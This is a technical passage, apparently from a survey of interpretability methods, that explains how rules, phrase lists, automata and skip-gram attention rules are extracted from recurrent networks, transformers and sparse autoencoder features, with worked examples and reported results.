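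## Phrase patterns and automata from recurrent networks

A condition such as "'not' comes directly before 'good'" takes word order into account, which Anchors' lists of words do not. Recurrent networks, the standard models for text until transformers replaced them in the late 2010s, also process words in order. They take in one word at a time and keep a list of numbers, called the state, which they update after each word:

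$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th word, $h_t$ is the state after that word, and $g$ is the same function at every step. A last layer turns the final state into a label. Researchers have extracted two kinds of rules from these networks: phrases that indicate a label, and automata that describe how one state leads to another. Most of this work is now of historical interest, but some has carried over to transformers.

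### The contribution of each word

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used the most common recurrent network of the time, the LSTM. Its state includes a memory $c_t$, which changes with each word as follows:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory remains. The second term is what the new word adds. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the final memory is a sum with one term per word:

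$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, i_j\, \tilde{c}_j$$

Suppose the memory is a single number. The first word adds 1.0, and at the second word the network halves the memory and adds 0.2. The final memory is 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from the first word and 0.2 from the second. Murdoch and Szlam also tried a simpler method that compares the memory before and after each word. This would assign 1.0 to the first word and −0.3 to the second, because it counts the forgetting as part of the second word's contribution.

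They then convert each word's share of the memory into a factor for each class. A class's score is the product of its factors for all the words, so a factor above 1 raises the score and a factor below 1 lowers it.

### Phrases as rules

The program treats runs of neighbouring words as candidate phrases if all the words have factors above 1.1 for some class. It scores each candidate by multiplying the factors of its words, averaging the products over all occurrences of the phrase, and dividing the average for one class by the average for the other. If "hidden gem" occurs twice, with products of 3 and 2 for "positive" and 0.4 and 0.6 for "negative", its score is $2.5/0.5 = 5$ in favour of "positive".

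The phrases are one to five words long and are listed from highest to lowest score. To classify a new text, the program goes down the list and returns the class of the first phrase that occurs in the text. The top phrases for negative reviews include "worst customer service ever" and "fart jokes". A phrase's score is an average over real texts, unlike an anchor's precision.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The Yelp reviews and the film reviews (SST) are either positive or negative. WikiMovies contains questions about films, and each answer is a name or term in a Wikipedia article.

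| Task | LSTM | Phrases | Phrases, simpler method | Phrases, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Film reviews | 87.3 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
| WikiMovies | 80.1 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 57.4 |

The last column uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the network is to each word. Accounting for forgetting helps most on Yelp and WikiMovies and makes little difference on the film reviews, which are single sentences.

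On WikiMovies, the patterns include a slot for a name, as in "written by" followed by any name. The rules lose less accuracy here than on reviews, probably because Wikipedia's film articles open with similar wording ("is a 1995 western film directed by"). This similarity makes the articles a narrow domain in the sense of Smeulders and colleagues. For questions about which films a person wrote, the phrases match the network's accuracy of 88%.

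Murdoch and Szlam say the phrases approximate the network on WikiMovies with less than 6% error. That figure is the gap in accuracy between the two, and they don't report fidelity. For the two review tasks, the classifiers' accuracies limit fidelity to between 82% and 91% on Yelp and between 64% and 89% on the film reviews. Fidelity is highest if the classifiers' mistakes overlap as much as possible and lowest if they never overlap.

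### Sentences that the phrases get wrong

Murdoch and Szlam list film reviews that the network classified correctly but phrase matching did not. One review calls its topic "a great subject for a movie" and then complains that Hollywood squandered it, but the phrase "is a great" had already led to a positive label. In another, "witty dialogue" describes the classic that a boring film is based on. A third calls a film a "mess" but also describes it as gorgeous and mind-blowing.

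A longer phrase could cover the first case, but "is a great subject for a movie, but" has eight words, and few other reviews will contain it. The program also requires an exact match, so every rewording needs its own entry in the list. The review of the gorgeous mess has a different problem. It contains the words that reveal the reviewer's opinion, but the program ignores them because "mess" comes first in its list.

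### A rule set with a memory

An automaton can take account of all the earlier symbols in a string without listing them. It has a fixed number of states and a rule for each combination of state and symbol. The following automaton accepts any string of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, a task known as parity.

The automaton has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 0 leaves it in the same state, and a 1 moves it to the other. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in "odd". For the string 1011, it moves to "odd", stays there, moves back to "even" and finishes in "odd", so it accepts.

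The automaton has four rules, such as "if the state is *even* and the next symbol is 1, go to *odd*", which work for strings of any length. A rule set over positions ("the first symbol is 1 and the second is 0 and ...") would need $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ conjunctions for strings of 20 symbols alone. The automaton avoids this growth because its state records only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

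### Queries and counterexamples

A recurrent network also moves from state to state, but its states are lists of numbers with no obvious boundaries between them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for a small automaton that accepts the same strings. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It needs answers to two kinds of query: whether the network accepts a given string, and whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings. Running the network answers the first. The second is probably intractable, so they approximate it:

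1. L* runs short strings through the network and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. A second program divides the network's possible states into regions, starting with a single region, and treats each region as a state of a rougher automaton.
3. The program explores both automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings, until they conflict.
4. It runs the disputed string through the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a new automaton. If the rougher one is wrong, the program splits a region and continues.

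For parity, L* would find that the network rejects the empty string and "0" but accepts "1", so the automaton needs a second state. The network also accepts "10" and rejects "11", which gives the remaining transition rules.

Every counterexample is a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, so L* never adds a state without evidence from the network. But the process stops when the two automata agree, which doesn't prove that either matches the network on all strings.

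Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. One of them contains every string without three 0s in a row. The method recovered the correct automaton for each grammar in under two seconds. They also trained networks on random languages with three symbols and ten states. In the main test, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of strings, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides the range of each of the network's numbers into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

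### Counting

No finite automaton can check whether parentheses balance, because it would have to count how many are open, and that number has no limit. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on this task, using strings with up to 11 levels of nesting. L* first proposed an automaton that was correct for shallow nesting. Each counterexample then extended the automaton by one level, and it reached eight levels within the 400-second time limit.

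The resulting automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. An automaton for eight levels needs only ten states, one for each number of open parentheses from 0 to 8 and one for strings that have already failed. But it doesn't express the general rule, which fits in a sentence: add one for each opening parenthesis, subtract one for each closing parenthesis, never go below zero and finish at zero. So the chosen format can be unable to express a rule even when the rule is short, as with Liartis and colleagues' queries for the handwritten 1.

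With two kinds of bracket, the automaton also has to track which kind is open at each level. It needs 511 states for eight levels and over two million for 20, not counting the state for failed strings. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) describes the same exponential growth for a class of nested grammars.

### Networks that learned something else

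The search also found an unbalanced string that one of the parenthesis networks accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,700 training strings. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were "annoyingly frequent".

One network was trained to recognise strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with any number of letters in between. It scored 100% on both its training and test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for this language. But 85 seconds later, the search found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains none of the digits 2 to 5. By the time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states. The search produced an automaton with 441 states for a network trained on simple lists in a data format, and one with 134 states for a network trained on email addresses. The email network accepted "25.net", and its automaton did little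 better than chance on the training strings.

The small automaton in the digit example describes the task accurately but not the network. The large one matches the network much better, but its 118 unnamed states are hard to interpret. A person can label the parity automaton's states "even" and "odd", but there may be no such labels for a network with irregular behaviour. The counterexamples are probably more useful in these cases, since anyone can see that "25.net" isn't an email address.

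### Twenty thousand words

An automaton for parity needs four rules, one for each combination of its two states and two symbols, and a few short strings are enough to find them all. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) applies automata to ordinary text. One of its collections, a set of news headlines called QC, has 20,317 different words, so an automaton with 40 states has 812,680 combinations of state and word.

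L* would need far too many queries here, so they build the automaton from the network's behaviour on the headlines. After each word, the network gives a probability for each of seven topics. A clustering program puts similar sets of probabilities into the same state. The automaton is weighted, meaning it can be partly in several states at once. Each word has a table showing how often the network moved from one state to another when it received that word.

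The headlines contain 205,927 words in total, and each occurrence shows the network in only one state. At least three quarters of the 812,680 combinations must therefore remain unseen, and the true share is higher because common words repeat. Wei and colleagues estimate the number of occurrences of a typical word with Zipf's law, according to which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. For $m$ different words and $N$ words in total, the median is

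$$\frac{2N}{m \ln m} = \frac{2 \times 205{,}927}{20{,}317 \times 9.92} \approx 2$$

So about half of the words occur at most twice, and their tables are nearly empty.

### Lost context

Merging states can also discard differences that matter later in a sentence. For example, a network might give the unfinished sentences "The plot is" and "The plot is hardly" the same probability of beginning a positive review, which would put them in the same state. If the next word is "original", the first becomes praise and the second a complaint. The network's memory can distinguish the two, but the automaton has only one rule for "original" in that state, so it treats them the same way.

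More states would separate the two sentences but leave fewer examples for each state. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), an extended version of the earlier paper, Wei, Zhang and colleagues found that automata without a good way of filling the gaps got steadily worse as the number of states rose from 10 to 50.

### Three repairs

The first repair fills the gaps with evidence from similar states. Suppose there are three states, and the network received a certain word four times in state 1 and twice in state 2, but never in state 3. From state 1 it stayed once and moved to state 2 three times. From state 2 it moved to state 1 once and stayed once. If state 3 is twice as similar to state 1 as to state 2, the weighted counts are

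$$2 \times (1, 3, 0) + 1 \times (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0)$$

or shares of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Many words change nothing, so the method mixes these shares with the possibility of staying in state 3. With equal weights, the missing row becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

The second repair makes the automaton stay in its current state with an extra probability $\alpha$ at every word, so that earlier words keep some influence, but this influence fades quickly. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value used for headlines, the result of the current step has a weight of 60%, and the result from three words earlier has a direct weight of only about 4%. The repair therefore helps little with a review whose sentiment reverses halfway through.

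The third repair creates more text by replacing words with synonyms or with a placeholder for an unknown word, then runs the network on the new sentences. The table shows fidelity in percent for the headlines and for toxic and non-toxic Wikipedia comments.

| Automaton | Headlines | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled with zeros | 26 | 57 |
| Gaps filled with equal probabilities | 60 | 86 |
| Gaps filled from similar states | 80 | 91 |
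| The same, with extra probability of staying | 82 | 92 |
| The same, with more text | 84 | 94 |

Most of the improvement comes from filling the gaps. The extra probability of staying adds only two points for headlines in this sequence, but it adds 11 when the gaps contain equal probabilities. This suggests that its benefit partly overlaps with that of filling the gaps, since staying in the current state at an unfamiliar word is better than scattering across all states. According to the 2023 version, the extra probability makes the automaton's label agree with the network's more often, but makes its probabilities match less well.

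A fidelity of 84% for seven topics is respectable. But with 40 states and 20,317 words, the tables need about 32 million entries, and Wei and colleagues concede that the rules in them are hard to grasp. They instead use the tables to calculate how much each word contributes to a label. Murdoch and Szlam's method also began by calculating these contributions.

### Automata from transformers

A transformer doesn't carry a state from word to word, because attention gives it access to all the words at once. Some researchers write rules for attention, while others still look for automata. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extract an automaton from that network. When the transformer had learned a small artificial language perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on every test string. For four languages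 that the transformer had failed to learn, agreement was between 69% and 76%, and the automata had around 30 states.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that such an automaton reflects the states of the imitation. They applied Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer, using its activations just before the output layer as the state. On six small languages, they recovered the correct automaton in 17 of 18 runs, with parity the exception. The transformers learned parity from strings of 32 symbols, but on strings of 100 symbols they were right on only 46% of the last ten positions. Parity's two-state automaton is about as simple as a rule set can be, but it doesn't describe what these transformers do with long strings.

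These experiments use artificial languages. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) comes closer to ordinary text by learning automata from GPT-2, an early language model, while restricting what the model can write. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with ordinary computer arithmetic and without its final softmax is exactly equivalent to a special kind of automaton. But the automaton's states are long strings of bits that encode the transformer's activations, so it is no easier to read than the transformer.

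A small preprint by Abdullah X (2026), *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, adds a check that matters for any extraction of this kind. The data came from a random process with four hidden states, each of which produces one of six symbols with certain probabilities. X trained small transformers to predict the next symbol, sorted their activations into four clusters, and compared the moves between clusters with the true moves between hidden states. The table shows the mismatch (lower is better).

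| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, the trained transformer's clusters recover the process well, but clusters from a transformer with random weights do almost as well. The state can be read from the symbols themselves, so finding the right automaton there is no evidence that the transformer learned it. Training makes a clear difference only in the middle row. X also replaced activations inside the trained transformers with activations from other sequences. In the first two cases, replacements from the same cluster changed the prediction clearly less than replacements from a different cluster, which is some evidence that the clusters matter to the computation. In the last case, where the symbols barely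 reveal the state, this difference almost disappeared.

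## Rules for the features of a language model

A rule that links the current word to an earlier one suits a transformer better than an automaton does, because a transformer doesn't carry a state from word to word. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extract rules of this kind from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each rule set describes when a single feature inside the model becomes active, not which word the model predicts next. Describing one feature is a much smaller task than explaining a whole classifier.

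### Attention heads and their features

GPT-2 splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. The small version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. As in a vision transformer, a head computes a weighted mixture of information from different positions, but here it uses only the current position and earlier ones:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} W_V \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(\mathbf{x}_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{x}_m)}$$

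The vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ belongs to position $i$, and $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $i$. The shares add up to 1. As Sawant and Krejčí explain, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the information comes from, while $W_V$ and a further matrix that writes the result back determine what information moves.

The individual numbers in these vectors mean little to a reader, so Friedman and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to rewrite them:

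$$\mathbf{x}_i \approx \sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is its activation. They use an existing dictionary of 24,576 features for the vectors that enter a head. For each head's output, they trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on two billion tokens of web text. The rules explain the output features, using the input features as predicates.

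### Value scores and attention scores

Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect one output feature. Leaving out the approximation error, the activation of that feature at position $t$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\text{value}(k)\Big), \qquad \text{value}(k) = \mathbf{d}_k^\top W_V^\top \mathbf{u}$$

The value score of an input feature $k$ measures how much it raises or lowers the output feature when its token receives attention. The attention shares also depend on input features, since

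$$a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(\mathbf{x}_t) f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\text{attn}(q,k)\Big), \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = \mathbf{d}_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{d}_k$$

Here the query $q$ is a feature of the current token, and the key $k$ is a feature of the token that may receive attention. A high attention score means that $q$ directs the current token's attention to tokens with $k$. Both scores depend only on the weights, so one can calculate them without running any text through the model.

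One first-layer feature is active on the last word of "If that's his attitude, then". The query "then" has an attention score of 0.132 with the key "If", which has a value score of 0.139. At "then", the attention head attends more to "If", which raises the feature's activation.

### Ranking ten thousand pairs

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million query-key pairs. To reduce this number, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways.

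One ranking multiplies the two scores. "If" and "then" get $0.139 \times 0.132 = 0.018$, while "If" and "you" get 0.012. This method does not account for which words occur together in real text. One of the higher-scoring pairs for the same feature combines "Both" with a query labelled "pos69". If the label refers to the 69th position in a text, the pair could not occur in the experiments, which used 64-token snippets.

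The other ranking uses a small set of example texts. It multiplies each pair's attention score by a dummy variable set to 1 and calculates how much the output feature would change if that variable changed slightly. A pair that never occurs in the examples has no effect, so it ranks at the bottom. This ranking identifies more of the active cases with fewer pairs, but with lower precision.

### Skip-gram rules

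Each selected pair becomes a skip-gram rule, which holds when the key occurs anywhere before the query or on the same token. For example, "... [If] ... [then]" means that the current word is "then" and "If" occurred earlier, with any number of words in between. The rule set predicts that the output feature is active if at least one of its rules holds.

Friedman and colleagues give a rule that promotes "English" when the name of a Canadian city comes before "speaks". This rule only illustrates the format, whereas the "If ... then" rule comes from GPT-2.

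One skip-gram covers every distance between "If" and "then", which removes some of the variation that makes rules over word positions so long, but different wordings still require more rules. Another first-layer feature responds to text about cars, and its top pairs combine the keys "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with queries such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat".

### Absence rules

A rule set that predicts "English" when a Canadian city comes before "speaks" would need an exception for Montreal, where many people speak French. An absence rule provides this exception by stating that a certain key suppresses the output feature. In Friedman and colleagues' illustration, "Montreal" before "speaks" suppresses "English".

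They found a real example in the first layer. One feature is active on "com" at the end of a web address, where the key is "://", but not in "http://twitter.com". The scores explain why:

| Key | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

Suppose all three input features have an activation of 10 and these two keys receive all the attention. If only "://" is present, the output feature's activation is $10 \times 0.119 = 1.19$. Adding "twitter" changes the shares of attention. The exponents are $10 \times 10 \times 0.079 = 7.9$ and $10 \times 10 \times 0.097 = 9.7$, so "twitter" gets about $e^{1.8} \approx 6$ times as much attention as "://", or 86% against 14%. The activation becomes

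$$0.14 \times 1.19 - 0.86 \times 0.07 \approx 0.11$$

Nearly all of the drop comes from the attention that "://" loses, and very little from the slightly negative value score of "twitter". Because attention shares must add up to 1, any word that receives a lot of attention can switch off a feature that depends on another word.

Such exceptions are hard to discover from examples. People usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For this feature, those texts are web addresses without "twitter", so a reader would probably name it "end of a web address" and have no reason to suspect an exception. Testing the name on other addresses would reveal the exception only if someone happened to try a Twitter link.

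### Counting rules

Some features depend on how often a word occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times.

Attention can count in this way if the head also gives a fixed amount of attention to something else, such as a marker at the start of the text. Suppose the marker has a weight of 9 and every "games" has a weight of 1. The word's total share of attention after $n$ occurrences is

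$$\frac{n}{9 + n}$$

which is 0.10 for one occurrence, 0.18 for two and 0.25 for three. A feature that becomes active above 0.20 would therefore need three. No skip-gram rule can express this condition, because a skip-gram only tests whether a word is present.

A rule can also compare two counts. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work by Yao and others on how an attention head can check whether parentheses balance by subtracting the number of closing ones from the number of opening ones. No finite automaton can express this condition for unlimited nesting. Friedman and colleagues isolate only a few counting rules in GPT-2 and don't estimate how common such rules are.

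### How well the skip-grams predict activations

To test the skip-grams, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head. For each feature, they took the 100 positions with the strongest activations and 100 random positions where the activation was zero, then used half to select rules and half to test them. Their appendix instead reports 150 of each and adds a validation set, but in both descriptions they tested each feature on about 50 active and 50 inactive positions.

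The rules only have to predict whether the feature is active. The overall score combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of active cases that the rules catch:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

When half the cases are active, answering "active" every time gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. A rule set that never applies counts as having a precision of 1, which inflates the average precision of very short rule sets.

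Larger sets of rules describe the features better, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 skip-grams describe a majority of the features well, though they don't give a cutoff for "well". Features in higher layers need more rules and still score worse. This may be because those features depend on more complicated conditions, but Friedman and colleagues also suggest that the problem may be the dictionary of input features.

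### Why the test is easier than real text

The active test cases are the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, which are likely to be the clearest. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 snippets, the test uses the 100 strongest, and the rules cover 400, including those 100. The rules' recall would be 100% in the test but only 40% over all the active snippets. An interpretation that fits only the strongest activations may therefore be wrong for most of the snippets that activate the feature.

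Choosing the inactive cases at random also makes high precision easier for the rules to reach, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. A snippet about gardening that contains neither "If" nor "then" is easy to classify correctly. A snippet that contains both words but leaves the feature inactive is harder, and few random snippets are like that.

Real text also contains far more inactive cases than the test does. Suppose the rules catch every active case and wrongly apply to 2% of the inactive ones. With 50 of each, they make one false prediction, and their precision is $50/51$, or 98%. Now take 10,000 positions in ordinary text, with the feature active at 100 of them. The rules wrongly apply to 198 of the other 9,900, so their precision is

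$$\frac{100}{100 + 198} \approx 34\%$$

The rules and the feature are the same in both cases. The test therefore gives useful evidence that skip-grams capture what the features respond to most strongly, but it doesn't show how often the rules would be right on a newspaper article.

The test also leaves out how strongly a feature activates, as binarisation does in ERIC and NeSyFOLD. Other researchers have compared predicted and actual activation strength, or tested several ranges of activation separately.

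### Three figures for absence rules

The paper gives three different figures for how common absence rules are. The abstract gives over a quarter of the features in the first layer. The introduction gives over a third of "skip-gram features", apparently also in the first layer, and the results section gives a majority of skip-gram features without naming a layer.

The appendix resolves most of the apparent conflict between these figures. It gives the share of output features in each layer that have at least one distractor, meaning a key that draws more attention than the feature's main key and has a negative value score. This share rises in higher layers, so it can be a quarter or a third in the first layer and still be a majority over the whole model. The difference between a quarter and a third may just be loose wording, since any share above a third is also above a quarter.

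All three figures count exceptions that the weights make possible, whether or not they occur in text. The search for a distractor covers a dictionary of 24,576 features, and a value score barely below zero is enough to qualify. Some distractors may hardly ever occur alongside the main pair.

Evidence from text is therefore more informative. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a feature's main skip-gram also contained its distractor, and the average activation was lower in those examples. Friedman and colleagues then inserted the distractor one to four times at the beginning of first-layer examples, and the activation fell further with each copy. A neutral word inserted the same number of times would make a good control, because any added word takes some attention and shifts the other words to new positions.

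### A hundred rules for one feature

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with 2,048 output features in these dictionaries. At 100 rules per feature, a complete description of the heads would contain

$$144 \times 2{,}048 \times 100 \approx 29 \text{ million}$$

rules. The attention layers themselves have about 28 million weights. The list would therefore have slightly more entries than the thing it explains, and it would still leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the model's other weights.

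A single set of rules is easier to read than its size suggests. If 100 rules combine ten keys with ten queries, a reader can treat them as two short lists. For the feature about cars, a reader can summarise many pairs as "a vehicle, followed by a word about driving or car parts". But somebody has to write that summary, and it will cover pairs that the rules do not. For example, "bus" may fit the summary without being a key.

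An explanation of one sentence is also much shorter, because it only needs the pairs that occur in that sentence. Friedman and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kamath and others that traces attention in this way for individual prompts. That work doesn't describe the head globally, which is what Friedman and colleagues aimed to do.

### From tokens to named features

In the first layer, input features correspond to particular tokens, so the rules can use words that anyone can check. In later layers, attention works on vectors that already mix information from several words, so "the token is *If*" no longer adequately describes an input feature.

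One could replace each later feature with the rules that describe it one layer down. Suppose a feature has 100 rules, each naming two features, and each of those has 100 rules of its own. Writing out all combinations gives $100 \times 100 \times 100$, or a million, rules after one step. The description is also incomplete if it ignores the feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

The alternative is to name the later features by reading examples, as researchers usually do. A rule such as "[feature 812] ... [feature 4,077]" then depends on two names, plus a third for the feature it explains. If any of these names were wrong, the rule would mislead readers even if the scores were exactly right.

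Some patterns would still need long descriptions even if every feature were perfectly named. Sawant and Krejčí describe induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase. After "Aunt Sally" has occurred once, another "Aunt" leads the model to predict "Sally". The general rule is to find the last occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. A list of skip-grams can't refer to "the current word" in general, so even for the single prediction "Sally", it needs one rule for every word that might have come before the name. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens.

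Friedman and colleagues also assume that the same input feature attracts a head's attention and carries the information the head copies. This assumption often fails. For example, a head may attend to the previous word because of its position, then copy whether that word is an adjective. The position feature then has the high attention score, while the adjective feature has the high value score.

### Surface patterns and concepts

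In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many features stand for a concept in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a much newer model than GPT-2 small with more than 70 times as many parameters (nine billion). They did not extract rules, so their results concern only the features that such rules would use as predicates.

They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on one of the model's middle layers and sampled 1,000 features from each. For every sampled feature, a language model saw ten texts that activated it strongly, without knowing which method had produced it. A feature passed if

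- one stable concept or function explained at least six of the ten texts, and
- no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, was enough to explain the pattern.

Only 17.2% of the features from a standard token-level dictionary passed. The other 82.8% include both surface patterns and features with no recognisable pattern.

Two kinds of failure in a language model's features affect rule extraction very differently. A feature that matches a surface pattern, such as "the token is *twitter*", gives an excellent predicate because its meaning is clear and anyone can check it, although it misses other ways of saying the same thing. A feature with no recognisable pattern can't be turned into a readable predicate at all.

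A concept can pass by fitting only six of the ten strong examples, and these examples don't test the weaker cases in which a rule also treats the feature as active. A single language model judged the concepts in the census, and its verdicts weren't checked against human judgments.

Wang and colleagues instead average the model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before training the dictionary. With this method, 34.8% of the features passed, about twice as many. Sampling error is only two or three percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which features they sampled. However, a feature for a whole passage no longer identifies a particular word. It could be used in a rule about an article's topic, but not directly in an attention rule that links "If" to "then".

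### Concepts without their usual words

A separate test used passages with and without familiar cue words, such as "wait", which often accompanies backtracking (revising a plan after running into an obstacle). But "Please wait by the entrance" involves no change of plan, and a passage can describe someone turning back from a blocked road without using the word.

Wang and colleagues chose the best feature for backtracking in each dictionary and set its detection threshold so that at most 5% of unrelated documents would count as backtracking. They then tested these features on rewritten passages that kept the reasoning but dropped the cues. The passage-level feature detected 66% of these passages, while the features from two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%, about what chance would produce.

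The test is designed to be hard for token-level features. The rewriting removed the words that activated them, and a second set of passages kept those words but removed the reasoning. Backtracking is also only one of five kinds of reasoning in the study. Still, a rule that names such a feature "backtracking" would be wrong about nearly all of these rewritten passages. "A word like *wait* occurs" would probably be a more accurate name.

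### Features against simple classifiers

If learned features match the concepts that people use, those concepts should be easy to detect from a few features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, another model with about nine billion parameters. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether an athlete plays basketball.

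For each task, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a simple linear classifier on them. The baselines, which included five standard kinds of classifier, used the model's original activations instead. To compare the two fairly, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then checked whether adding the feature-based classifiers to the available methods improved that practitioner's final results.

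With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner would choose a feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average result got slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help more under difficult conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare, and flipped the labels of up to half the examples. Features gave no meaningful advantage on average under any of these conditions.

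They also tried eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, such as text in another language. The feature-based classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. For detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight features included one described as mentions of living rooms and another as materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the classifier's score on the changed data by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An accidental correlation could easily add a feature about experiments to a rule for living rooms, as it could add a mirror to a rule for bathrooms.

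Features could still serve as predicates despite these results. A person who wants readable rules might accept a small loss of accuracy, and Kantamneni and colleagues were testing whether features offer an advantage over strong alternatives. A bigger problem for short rules is that accuracy improved with the number of features, since additional features would add little if a single one captured the whole concept.

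### Twenty concepts for a text classifier

Training a dictionary for one task makes it easier to check whether the model uses the dictionary's features. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues did this in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) for seven models with 110 million to eight billion parameters. The models classified news articles by topic, film reviews and tweets by sentiment, and tweets by whether they were offensive.

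Le Bail and colleagues' method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the model's labels from a few features. Training penalizes any feature that is active on more than 10% of the texts. They compare ClassifSAE with a plain sparse autoencoder and with HI-Concept, which is trained directly to find concepts that influence the label. Each method could use up to 20 concepts.

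The table shows averages over the seven models, calculated from their results for each model.

| Method | Labels kept, % | Labels changed by removing a concept, % | Similarity of texts | Texts with the concept active, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 95 | 7 | 0.19 | 30 |
| HI-Concept | 99 | 21 | 0.12 | 51 |
| ClassifSAE | 97 | 13 | 0.41 | 9 |

"Labels kept" is how often the model gives the same answer when its internal vector is replaced with one rebuilt from the concepts. It resembles fidelity, except that the concepts keep their exact strengths. Rules that reduced each strength to true or false would probably score lower.

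The next column counts only texts on which the removed concept was active. Removing a concept gives much better evidence that the model relies on it than a correlation would, and the papers on ERIC and NeSyFOLD lack this kind of test.

"Similarity of texts" uses another language model to judge how alike texts that share a concept are. A score of 0.41 means they are 0.41 standard deviations more similar than random pairs from the same collection. ClassifSAE does best on this measure, but HI-Concept's concepts have more effect on the label, so the concepts that affect the label most are not the ones that look most coherent.

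Because ClassifSAE trains its concepts to reproduce labels, they may partly encode the classes, as the sparse concept layer for images did. A concept that only meant "sports article" would also score well on similarity. The example concepts are more specific, with names such as "Cybersecurity-Spam" for part of the technology news. The low share of active texts also suggests that concepts divide the classes into smaller groups, though the penalty largely forces this.

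Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five doctoral students in related fields a tool for inspecting a news classifier with 6,144 features. Some students couldn't interpret the features or reproduce their behaviour, so they doubted the features' quality. A feature may respond differently to a highlighted phrase when a user copies it into the tool's test box, because the feature's activation also depends on words outside the phrase. In such cases, a predicate that mentions only the phrase is incomplete.

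### Clusters of embeddings

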